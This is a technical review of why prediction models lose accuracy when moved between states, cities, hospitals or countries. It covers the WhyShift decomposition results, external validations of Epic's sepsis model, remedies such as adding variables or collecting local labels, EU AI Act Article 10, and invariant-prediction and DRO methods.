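| Task and kind of target | Pairs tested | Lost more than 5 points | Mostly because of a changed mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, other states | 200 | 69 | 67 |
| Moving house, other states | 200 | 99 | 84 |
| Public health insurance, other states | 200 | 115 | 104 |
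| Taxi rides, other cities | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accident delays, other states | 39 | 25 | 12 |
| Public health insurance, later years | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The model lost five points or less in 317 of the 600 survey pairs between states. A state that uses such a model from another state therefore has a roughly even chance of a larger loss. When a larger loss occurs, the main component is usually a changed mapping from inputs to outcome. The headline share covers only the pairs with these larger losses.

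These pairs are far from independent, because each survey task has only four source states, all tested on nearly the same targets. Results also varied a good deal by source. The insurance model from Nebraska lost more than five points in 39 of 50 targets, while the one from Indiana did so in 13. For accidents, the mapping explained most of the loss in all seven of the Texas model's large failures, but in only two of seven for Florida and three of eleven for Minnesota.

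In an August 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and again found that changed mappings were the most common kind of shift.

### Accuracy at home as a guide to accuracy elsewhere

A developer without labels from the target will usually choose the model that does best in the source. This is sensible if models that are more accurate in the source are also more accurate in the target, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line" after a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues. Under covariate shift, both places have the same mapping from inputs to labels, so a model that captures it better should usually do better in both.

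When the mapping changes, fitting a model more closely to the source can increase its error in the target. In the tutoring example, the best slope was 2 in state A and −0.5 in state B. A model with a slope of 1 has an excess squared error of 1 in A and 2.25 in B. Changing the slope to 2 removes the excess error in A but raises it to 6.25 in B.

To see whether this happens in real data, Liu and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for all their configurations and fitted a straight line in each setting. R², the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.84 in the age setting and 0.75 for New York in 2010 and 2017, where changes in the inputs caused most of the loss. In the five settings that compare two places, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.51.

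The 2023 preprint of the study also compares how the same Californian income model performed in two other places. The model lost 9.9 points in South Dakota, nearly as much as in Puerto Rico, but changes in the mapping accounted for 65% of the loss in South Dakota and 89% in Puerto Rico. R² was higher for South Dakota (0.50) than for Puerto Rico (0.19), as Liu and colleagues would expect.

The pattern is less regular across the five settings that compare places. Bogotá has the largest mapping share (100%) and the highest R² (0.51), while Oregon has the smallest share and the lowest R². The evidence that changed mappings weaken the link therefore comes mostly from comparing these five settings with two others, one artificial and one that compares time periods.

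Even so, choosing a model by its source accuracy can mean much lower accuracy in another state. In Mississippi, XGBoost predicted who had moved house with 80.0% accuracy, three points better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. In Hawaii, XGBoost fell to 71.2%, while logistic regression was 76.9% accurate. One method designed to withstand shifts reached 78.6% in Hawaii, but its accuracy was the same to within a tenth of a point in every run, so it may have given nearly everyone the same answer.

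In contrast, Gardner and colleagues report a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy for the 15 tasks in TableShift. Both results can be right because the trend depends on which shifts a benchmark contains, and Gardner and colleagues suspected that covariate shift played a large part in TableShift. A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can't rely on either result.

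### Why the mappings changed

Liu and colleagues conjecture that changed mappings are so common because of missing features. For income, they suggest economic and political factors that vary between places and the survey doesn't record. They tested a specific missing variable, English proficiency, only for the Californian income model. For the other pairs, the decomposition alone can't show why the mapping changed.

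The $50,000 income threshold is a rival explanation. Suppose every worker in state B earns 60% as much as a worker with the same recorded facts in state A. A nurse who would earn $70,000 in A earns $42,000 in B, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". If the threshold in B were $30,000, the same recorded facts would give the same answer in both states. The answer changes because $50,000 marks a different position in B's pay scale, not because the model is missing a fact about the nurse.

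The local wage level could be called an omitted context variable, but the remedy depends on what the agency is trying to do. An agency that wants to find workers who are well paid by local standards should change the threshold, while one that has to apply a legal limit of $50,000 everywhere needs local wage data. A researcher could measure how much of the Puerto Rican loss comes from the threshold by setting it at the same income percentile in both places and repeating the decomposition.

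Much of the change may also be label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but people with each outcome keep the same mix of inputs. DISDE compares people with the same inputs, so it attributes a change in outcome frequency to the mapping wherever that change alters the model's error. If only the proportion of high earners differed between California and Puerto Rico, multiplying the predicted odds by 0.17 would correct every prediction, and a predicted chance of 60% would become about 20%. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues attribute most losses to the mapping, while in TableShift the losses followed the change in outcome frequency.

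A difference in the law is an obvious possible cause of the loss in the public health insurance task. Louisiana opened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to many more adults in 2016, and Nebraska did so in 2020. The survey data are from 2018, when only Louisiana had done this, and the task covers people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, many of whom such a law affects. Like the asset test, the law is context that the model omits, and it would directly affect a benefits agency that borrowed Nebraska's model. But the two states also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish how much of the loss the law caused.

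Differences in recording are harder to rule out. The accident labels depend on how long a delay someone recorded, and reporting practices may differ between California and Oregon. The New York and Bogotá taxi trips come from different datasets, which may not record the start and end of a trip at the same moment. Slower traffic in Bogotá is an equally plausible reason for the loss, and the 100% share is compatible with either explanation.

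### Sepsis models in different hospitals

Hospitals in many places have tested a commercial model that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic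 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of this model have found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, Epic reported that organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows the second version's results.

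| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC by visit | AUROC by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44.2% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The last two columns describe the same model and the same patients. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so researchers can evaluate each visit as a whole or each prediction separately. The model did better at Emory than at Oregon when evaluated by visit, but worse when evaluated by prediction. Part of the wide range in published results may therefore come from how researchers evaluated the model rather than where they tested it.

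These differences remained even though all four systems had adjusted the second version to their own patients before using it. The study doesn't show how the model would have performed without this adjustment. The improvement over the first version doesn't show how much the adjustment helped either, because Epic also switched from a form of logistic regression to decision trees.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the variation. The model did better where more sepsis began before or soon after arrival, and worse at the two sites that consisted only of large specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Four sites are too few to separate these factors, and either could affect performance even if the relationship between the model's inputs and sepsis were the same everywhere.

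A model's AUROC can differ between two hospitals even if patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both and the model predicts that risk exactly. Suppose a model sorts patients correctly into a low-risk group, in which 1% develop sepsis, and a high-risk group, in which 40% do. The AUROC is 0.88 in a hospital where 10% of patients are high-risk and 0.80 in one where half are. It is lower in the second hospital because a larger share of the patients without sepsis are in the high-risk group.

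The recorded outcome also depends on how doctors work. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period. Two hospitals with equally sick patients could therefore record different numbers of sepsis cases. Laboratory routines also affected which cases were counted, because the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The model's early scores are unreliable without one. This exclusion removed 9.8% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

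The first version may have omitted context more directly. It used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. How strongly a prescription points to sepsis depends on how readily doctors in that hospital prescribe antibiotics, and the model had no input for this. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics among the possible reasons for the model's poor results, but they didn't test whether adding a measure of prescribing habits would make the mapping more stable.

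### Other hospital models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined studies of Epic's sepsis model and four others, including models that predict deterioration, unplanned readmissions and missed appointments. The models' AUROC was lower and more variable in outside tests than Epic had reported. This is good evidence that a hospital should test such a model on its own patients, but weak evidence about omitted context, because developers' own figures can be too optimistic even when the mapping from inputs to outcomes is the same everywhere.

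Some transfers seem to go well. *Electronic-Medical-Record-Driven Machine Learning Predictive Model for Hospital-Acquired Pressure Injuries* (2025) reports that a model for predicting bedsores was robust across four other hospitals. All of them belong to the Mount Sinai system in New York, so they may share policies and staff training that other systems don't. Like a test across demographic groups within one dataset, a test across these hospitals doesn't show how the model would perform if the shared context changed.

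*Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether intensive care patients with sepsis will survive. The researchers tested it on 417 patients from a hospital in their own country and 2,069 from MIMIC-IV, an American database. The model did better on the American records, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 at the hospital.

The researchers used the American data to check whether ethnic differences had an effect. They attribute the better result to the larger sample and the more even balance of survivors and deaths. Neither explanation is convincing, because a larger sample makes an AUROC more precise but not higher, and the balance doesn't affect the AUROC if the scores within each group stay the same.

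The two datasets also seem to define death differently. At the hospital, the outcome was whether the patient was alive at discharge, and 16% had died. For the American patients, the outcome was based on the recorded date of death, which in MIMIC-IV can fall after discharge, and 58% counted as dead. Because predicting death in hospital is a different task from predicting death at some later date, the difference in AUROC can't be evidence for or against missing context until both datasets use the same definition.

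## Adding the missing variable or collecting local labels

When a model fails in a new state because the mapping has changed, the agency using it can add a variable that accounts for the change or collect correct answers from the new state. Liu and colleagues tried both remedies on the Californian income model that did badly in Puerto Rico.

### English proficiency in Puerto Rico

The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 Californian records to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 labelled records. They used their region-finding algorithm to find the group for which the relationship between workers' characteristics and income differed most between the two places. The group was college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment.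 With a neural network, the group was similar, but the women were aged 39 or over and could be in any occupation.

Many of these jobs depend on communication, and the main language is English in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues guessed that language affected incomes. The model had no input for language, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey and retrained the model.

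| Inputs | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Stated loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 71.8% | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.5% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

The losses calculated from the printed accuracies are 9.6 and 1.8 points, which don't exactly match the stated losses. With either set of figures, adding the new variable removed about four fifths of the loss. Accuracy in Puerto Rico also rose for all 22 methods in the study. But the variable added only 0.1 points in California, so a developer with only California data would have had little reason to include it.

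Liu and colleagues suggest that, with English proficiency among the inputs, the mapping is roughly the same in California and Puerto Rico, which seems too optimistic. If the mapping were the same and the model had learned it well, no other rule using the same inputs could do better in Puerto Rico. But predicting "no" for everyone there is wrong only about 10.6% of the time, while the model with English proficiency added is wrong 20.3% of the time. Either the mapping still differs, or the model learned it badly for people who are rare in California, such as managers who speak little English.

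The gain is also weak evidence that language causes the difference in incomes. If the model learned that Californians with poor English earn less than others with the same job and education, it would predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and would be right more often whatever the reason for their low incomes. A lawyer in San Juan who works entirely in Spanish may earn less than $50,000 because local pay is lower. Comparing fluent English speakers in the two places would be a direct check. If language is the explanation, those with the same recorded characteristics should be about equally likely to earn more than $50,000 in both places.

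### Why the variable did not help in South Dakota

The same Californian model also lost accuracy in South Dakota, but adding English proficiency did not significantly improve it there. This is probably because the mix of English proficiency barely differs, since most people in South Dakota speak English well, as do most college-educated workers in California. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of a new variable has to depend on the target.

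Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of college-educated workers who speak English well earn more than $50,000, compared with 40% of those who don't. If 90% of these workers speak English well in California, 97% in South Dakota and 30% in Puerto Rico, then 67%, 69% and 49% of them, respectively, earn more than $50,000. Language would account for a gap of 18 points between California and Puerto Rico, but only two points between California and South Dakota.

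Those two points are also in the wrong direction. In the real data, 27% of workers in South Dakota earn more than $50,000, compared with 41% in California. Better English can't explain lower incomes, so the model would need some other variable, perhaps local wages.

### What an added variable must satisfy

An added variable can correct the drift only if it helps to predict the output once the other inputs are known, its distribution differs between the source and the target, and it has the same effect in both places. The last condition may fail because, for instance, speaking English well might raise a manager's pay more in Los Angeles than in San Juan, where most of her customers speak Spanish. A model trained in California would then misjudge the effect of English in Puerto Rico, even with perfect data on who speaks it.

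Both places must record the variable the same way. On the census survey, people who speak another language at home rate their own English from "very well" to "not at all". The wording is the same everywhere, but people in San Juan may compare themselves with different neighbours than people in Los Angeles do.

A state that records a variable differently can appear to treat families differently. In the third state of the savings example, 40% of the families of four are above the savings limit. Of these, 10% receive food stamps, compared with 60% of the families below the limit. If the state's form covers only bank accounts, it may miss half of the families above the limit. The state would then record 80% of families as below the limit, but a quarter of those would really be above it. Their recorded rate of receipt would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. These figures match those of the fourth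 state, where families below the limit actually receive food stamps less often. An agency that added this savings column would wrongly conclude that the third state treats families below the limit differently.

The variable must vary in the training data and take the values that matter in the target. California has enough people with limited English for a model to learn something about their incomes. The South Dakota dataset has only 4,899 workers. If 2% of them speak little English, that is about 98 people across all occupations, and perhaps a handful of managers. A model trained there would have little basis for predicting a Puerto Rican manager's income, even with a column for English.

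Finally, the variable must be available when the model makes its prediction. Suppose an agency wants to find eligible families and invite them to apply for food stamps. Its old case files contain savings that a caseworker verified after each family applied, but nobody has verified the savings of families that haven't applied yet. If the agency used a family's own estimate instead, the variable would again be recorded in different ways.

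The agency must also obtain the variable for its old records, or collect new training data that include it. Liu and colleagues could do this easily because the Census Bureau had already asked about English. Cai and colleagues, who restored education to the employment model from West Virginia, note that collecting another variable often costs less than collecting enough data from Maryland to train a new model. But adding the variable may cost more than collecting local data if an agency has to contact thousands of past applicants to ask about their savings.

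### A place's name and its properties

When training data come from several states, the simplest way to add context is to include a column with the state's name, like the country tags that Lee and colleagues put in front of posts. The column covers every difference between those states, including ones nobody has identified, but it doesn't help with a state that isn't in the training data.

A model that receives a property of the place as a number, such as its savings limit in dollars, can apply what it learns to new places. Suppose three states have limits of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and 44%, 48% and 52% of similar families there receive food stamps. The model could learn that the rate rises by two percentage points for every extra $1,000, and it would then predict 50% for a new state with a limit of $5,000.

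The prediction is less trustworthy outside the range of the training data. For a limit of $15,000, the same straight line gives 70%. The true rate might be only 58%, because few of these families have savings between $6,000 and $15,000, so the higher limit makes few more of them eligible. Predicting the rate for a state with no limit is even harder, because no dollar amount represents "no limit". If a developer coded it as zero, the model would treat the most generous rule as the strictest.

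Even within the range, the model may have learned the wrong effect. Each state has only one savings limit, so a million records from the three states contain only three values of it. The rate might instead depend on outreach spending, which could happen to rise with the limit. A linear model with a constant and two state-level properties can generally fit any three rates exactly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for either explanation.

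Sometimes the developer can avoid this problem by applying the rule to each record. The model then receives a column recording whether the family's savings are above its state's limit, instead of the limit itself. This column varies within a state, so data from one state can show how much it matters. The neighbouring state has no asset test, so no family there is above a limit, and a model trained in the first state would give them all the first state's 60% rate for families below the limit. The true rate in the neighbouring state is 65%, so the error falls from 15 points to five without any records from that state.

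This works only because the developer has read the law and assumes that a family in a state with no limit behaves like a family below the limit in a state that has one. The data from the first state can't confirm this assumption, which could be wrong if abolishing the test also shortens the application form and so encourages more families to apply.

For the Californian income model, the developer could similarly replace the state's average wage with the average wage in each worker's county. County averages vary within California, so a model could learn from them how local pay affects the chance of earning more than $50,000. Average wages in Puerto Rico might still be lower than in almost every Californian county, in which case the model would have to extrapolate again.

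### When one number is enough

Labels from the target jurisdiction can improve a model even if nobody can identify the missing variable. How many labels it takes depends on what has changed. When only the inputs differ and their relationship to the labels is the same, the source data may already contain the information needed. In one age test by Cai and colleagues, young people were overrepresented in the training data, and reweighting it raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. In another, the training data included nobody over 25, so there were no older people to give more weight, but training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

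If the mapping has changed, the cheapest correction is to multiply the odds of every prediction by the same number. The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 20% to odds of 0.25. Under label shift, the right number is

$$k = \frac{r_B/(1-r_B)}{r_A/(1-r_A)}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the overall shares of positive cases in the source and the target. In the flu example, *k* is 2.25, which raises a feverish patient's odds of flu from 0.89 (47%) to 2 (67%). A clinic can estimate $r_B$ by testing a random sample of its patients.

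Applying the same correction to every prediction is not enough if the change differs between groups. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 50% of families of four and 20% of retired couples receive food stamps in a state with an asset test. In a state without the test, the true rates are 65% and 45%. The rate differs more for retired couples because they more often have savings that would disqualify them under the test. If both groups are equally large, the overall rate is 35% in the first state and 55% in the second. Multiplying all the odds by about 2.5 makes the average prediction correct for the second state, but the model then predicts 71% for the families, which is six points too high, and 39% for the couples, which is six points too low. Checking only the average would not reveal these errors.

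Multiplying the odds by one positive number also leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. If a model gives families a higher chance than couples, it still will after the correction, even where the couples' true chance is higher. Only a correction that treats the groups differently can fix that, and with many groups this amounts to refitting the model. To check whether refitting is necessary, an agency can choose the number using half of its local labels, then compare predicted and actual rates within important groups on the other half. If the rates match in each group, the single number is probably enough.

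### Fifty labels and 250 labels

In the example of one-word reviews, 24% of the "unpredictable" reviews in market B are positive, compared with 73% in market A. Suppose the shop in B doesn't know this and labels 50 such reviews at random. If the true rate is *p* and the shop labels *n* reviews, the standard error of its estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.06$$

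| Labelled reviews | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval if 24% of the sample is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 12% to 36% |
| 200 | 0.030 | 18% to 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 21% to 27% |

Fifty labels are enough to show that the answer "positive" is wrong in B, because the whole interval is far below both 50% and 73%, but they are too few to estimate the probability precisely. The odds at the top of the interval are about four times the odds at the bottom, so a correction based on these labels could be wrong by a factor of nearly two in either direction. If the 50 labels are split equally among ten kinds of review, each kind has five, and the standard error for a rate of 24% rises to 0.19.

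Developers can rarely refit a whole model from so few labels, so they usually combine the labels with the source data. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding 250 Puerto Rican records to the 20,000 from California. They compared records drawn at random from all of Puerto Rico with records drawn only from the group where the mapping differed most, using five methods that ranged from logistic regression to XGBoost. Records from that group improved accuracy more than randomly drawn ones, although the local records made up only 1.2% of the training data. Results were similar with 100, 200 and 300 records.

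Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and show the accuracies only in a bar chart, without exact figures. The search for the risk group also uses labelled target records. With small samples, XGBoost and another tree-based method overfitted so easily that the researchers used a random forest to find the group. A fairer comparison would count the labels used in this search and give the same number to the random sample.

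An agency can use records from the risk group to learn the mapping within that group, but it needs a random sample to estimate how common high incomes are in Puerto Rico or how accurate the model is overall. If it can collect 250 labels, it might draw 100 at random to measure the overall error and concentrate the rest where the error seems largest.

Local labels can also help an agency choose between models it already has. In the Puerto Rican case, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a model's settings. The three that used only Californian data gave similar results, while choosing by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved the tree-based methods and those designed to withstand shifts. This also requires a reasonable number of labels. If a model is about 75% accurate, its measured accuracy on 50 cases has a standard error of six percentage points, so the version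 that scores best out of 200 may have done so by chance.

### Privacy and sparse data

Sometimes an agency shouldn't collect or use the variable that would explain the drift. Savings are private, and English proficiency is closely related to national origin. If a lender used the improved income model, people with poor English would look less able to repay a loan. The prediction might be more accurate on average, but using it could amount to discrimination. Without the variable, though, the model makes larger errors for people who are far from its average.

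Liu and colleagues raise concerns about targeted data collection, including privacy and "predatory inclusion", which means bringing disadvantaged people into a service on terms that harm them. These concerns apply to their own example. In Puerto Rico, the risk group was partly defined by sex, so an agency would be asking certain women for information it did not ask of others.

Correcting each place separately also leaves small places with few labels for each correction. A common compromise is partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of the local estimate and the average rate across all places. If rates vary between places with a standard deviation of τ and the local estimate has a standard error of *s*, the local estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *s*²). Suppose the average rate across many markets is 40%, τ is 0.10, and 50 local labels give an estimate of 24% with a standard error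 of 0.06. The local estimate then gets a weight of about 0.73, and the combined estimate is 28%.

Partial pooling reduces the error on average, but it can increase the error for a place that is unusual for a known reason. A state that has just abolished its asset test should not have its estimate pulled towards states that still have one. In that case it makes more sense to pool only states with the same law.

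### What Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will set data requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission publishes the current wording online in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10*. Under paragraph 4, training, validation and testing data must take into account the features particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is meant to be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires.

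Other paragraphs of the article require developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address those gaps. Their data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom they intend to use the system, though they can combine several data sets to meet this requirement.

Paragraph 4 does not specify a remedy or how many local labels to collect. A developer might take a setting into account by collecting local data, or perhaps by adding a variable and testing its effect. Using local data offers more legal certainty because, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system complies with paragraph 4 if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting of its intended use.

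That presumption concerns the data and doesn't guarantee a correct mapping. Suppose a developer pools benefit records from ten countries and trains a model without a column for the country or its rules. The data may well reflect every setting in which authorities will use the model, but the model will still learn an average over ten sets of rules. Paragraph 4 doesn't expressly require the country's rules to be an input. Testing the model separately in each country would reveal the problem, but a single test on the pooled data might not.

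The Act also affects which variables a developer can use. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, but the AI Act allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to extend this exception beyond developers of high-risk systems to those who use them, and to other AI systems. The exception's stated purpose is to protect people from harms such as discrimination, so a developer who wants to add ethnic origin only to raise accuracy in another country could not safely rely on it.

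Article 10 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether using an unchanged model in another country would count as such a change. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

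## Methods for when the context cannot be recorded

An agency may be unable to record the missing variable because it is private or because nobody knows what it is. It may also have labelled records only from other places, and perhaps unlabelled records from the new state. Three families of methods address this situation. Invariant prediction keeps only relationships that hold in every training place. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst loss over a set of possible populations. Proxy methods use recorded traces of the hidden variable.

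All three differ from empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way of training a model, which minimises the average loss over the pooled training records.

### Relationships that hold in every training place

The best-known method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into two parts. One part, φ, turns the inputs into features, and the other, *f*, predicts the output from those features. If $R_e$ is the average loss in place *e*, IRM solves

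$$\min_{f,\phi}\ \sum_e R_e(f\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to } f \text{ being the best predictor from } \phi(x) \text{ in every place } e$$

Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation φ of the features for which a single predictor *f* is best in every jurisdiction, so φ has to drop any feature whose link to the output differs between them. A related method, V-REx, minimizes the sum of the jurisdictions' losses plus a constant β times their variance. Both methods assume that a relationship shared by the training jurisdictions will also hold in the target jurisdiction and is strong enough to be useful.

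*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this could work. A model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears, but the causes lead to cancer in the same way in both populations, so a model that uses only the causes can transfer from one to the other. If skin tone does not affect a second symptom, adding that symptom to the causes gives a model that is just as invariant and more accurate.

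Using only the causes of the output as inputs stops working when a hidden variable affects both those inputs and the output. In the tutoring example, the best prediction of a pupil's score is 2*x* in state A and −0.5*x* in state B, because the states give tutoring to different kinds of pupils. Suppose the amounts of tutoring have the same distribution in both states. For any feature φ(*x*) a developer constructs, the best prediction from it is $2E[x|\phi(x)]$ in A and $-0.5E[x|\phi(x)]$ in B. These are equal only if $E[x|\phi(x)]$ is zero, in which case the model predicts the average score for every pupil. The only invariant predictor therefore ignores tutoring, even though tutoring raises scores by the same amount in both states.

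Inputs can sometimes be combined to remove the effect of a hidden confounder, even when it affects all of them. Suppose a model predicts physics scores from marks in maths and reading. General attainment raises both marks equally and also raises the physics score, and it varies more between pupils in one state than in the other. A leaning towards maths raises the maths mark and lowers the reading mark by the same amount. Subtracting the reading mark from the maths mark cancels general attainment and leaves the leaning, whose relationship to physics scores is the same in both states. The model can then no longer use what the marks revealed about general attainment, so its errors are larger in the state where attainment varies more.

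Dharmakeerthi and colleagues designed a method that searches for such combinations. It needs labelled source records and unlabelled target records, and it minimises the source loss plus a penalty on any combination of inputs whose spread differs between the two places. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, nearly every solution where the search can stop is close to a combination free of the confounder. They assume that the confounder affects the inputs in the same way everywhere, which isn't true in the tutoring example. Because the spread of tutoring is the same in both states, the penalty would be zero and the method would use A's slope of 2 in B.

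### Minimising the worst loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ E_Q[\text{loss}(h)]$$

Here *h* is the model and $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of populations that the developer wants the model to handle. In Group DRO, the set consists of the groups in the training data, which may be places. Other versions include every population obtainable by reweighting the training records, up to some limit. The method protects against poor performance in a new place only if the set contains that place's population or a similar one.

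The table compares four models for the tutoring example by their squared error above the minimum possible in each state. It assumes that scores vary equally around the best line in A and B. It also includes a third state that concentrates tutoring even more on pupils who have fallen behind, so its best slope is −3.

| Model | Slope | State A | State B | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, with 90% of pupils from A | 1.75 | 0.06 | 5.06 | 22.56 |
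| Group DRO | 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 14.06 |
| True effect of tutoring | 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 16.00 |
| Invariant prediction | 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 9.00 |

Group DRO protects the smaller state because it minimizes the worst state's loss, however few pupils that state has. Invariant prediction performs best of the four in the third state. It protects against places where the relationship reverses more strongly than in training, but it makes predictions in state A much less accurate. In a new state with a slope of 1, it would do worse than any other model in the table.

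The versions that reweight records have a different weakness, which is that they can pull predictions towards 50%. In the state with an asset test, 50% of the families of four and 20% of the retired couples receive food stamps. Suppose the agency allows each rate to be up to 15 percentage points higher or lower in a new state, and minimises the worst-case squared error. The couples' rate could then be anywhere from 5% to 35%. An outcome is hardest to predict when its rate is close to 50%, so the worst case is 35%, and that becomes the prediction. The families' rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and their prediction stays at 50%.

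In the neighbouring state without the test, the true rates are 45% for the couples and 65% for the families. DRO moved the couples' prediction in the right direction and left the families' prediction unchanged. In a state with a stricter test, where only 5% of couples receive food stamps, DRO would make the couples' prediction 30 points too high instead of 15. The method moves predictions towards the cases that are hardest to predict, and whether this makes them more accurate depends on the target state.

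The limit of 15 points was also arbitrary. A limit of 25 points would have given the correct 45% for the couples, but the source data give no reason to choose it. Any prediction other than 20% increases the error for couples in the source, so a developer who chooses the limit by source performance will set it to zero, which reduces the method to ERM.

### How 22 methods ranked

The results of Liu and colleagues fit this account. The 22 methods in their WhyShift benchmark are three basic models, three ensembles of decision trees, five versions of DRO, six methods for imbalanced data and five for fairness. None is an invariant-prediction method like IRM.

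The methods ranked differently across the seven main settings. The tree-based methods did well on the target in six of the seven, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as the other methods did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tree-based methods may fit the source better and so start from a higher accuracy. The DRO methods were competitive in Hawaii, in Bogotá and among older Californians, but did worse in the other settings. The methods for imbalanced data and fairness, which were built on XGBoost, performed about as well as XGBoost alone.

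The accuracy of the DRO methods also varied widely across the 200 configurations tried for each method. Using Puerto Rican labels to choose the configuration helped DRO and the tree-based methods in Puerto Rico but did little for the methods for imbalanced data. Tuning this way requires labels, and DRO was meant for agencies that have none, though a small number may be enough.

The benchmark is a hard test for DRO for two reasons. The researchers built the DRO methods on a neural network, which often does worse than decision trees on tabular data, so part of the gap may come from the underlying model. For Group DRO, they also defined the groups by sex in the survey data and by hour of the day in the traffic data, and improving predictions for the worse-off sex in California does not necessarily prepare a model for Puerto Rico.

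### All inputs or only the causal ones

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested whether models do better with only causal inputs. According to Reddy and colleagues, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of 16 tabular datasets into causes of the output, arguable causes, consequences of the output, and other correlated variables. Models that used all the inputs did better overall than models restricted to the causes, or to the causes and arguable causes, both in the places the training data came from and in new ones.

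Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison of five training methods on datasets from TableShift. The table shows each method's average accuracy in new places, as a percentage.

| Method | Causes only | Causes and arguable causes | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ERM) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network (ERM) | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
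| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Using all inputs beat using only the causes for every method, by about three to seven points, but the middle option was slightly better than all inputs for three of the five methods. For all five, the change in accuracy in a new place was less favourable with only the causes than with all inputs, which is surprising because causal inputs are supposed to lose less accuracy there. XGBoost, for example, lost 11.3 points with only the causes and 8.2 with all inputs.

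The low scores of IRM and V-REx are weaker evidence than the comparison between sets of inputs, because that comparison holds within each method. The scores are averages over five random choices of each method's settings, and a badly chosen penalty can keep either method from learning much. V-REx was only 59.7% accurate even in the training places, compared with 85.2% for XGBoost.

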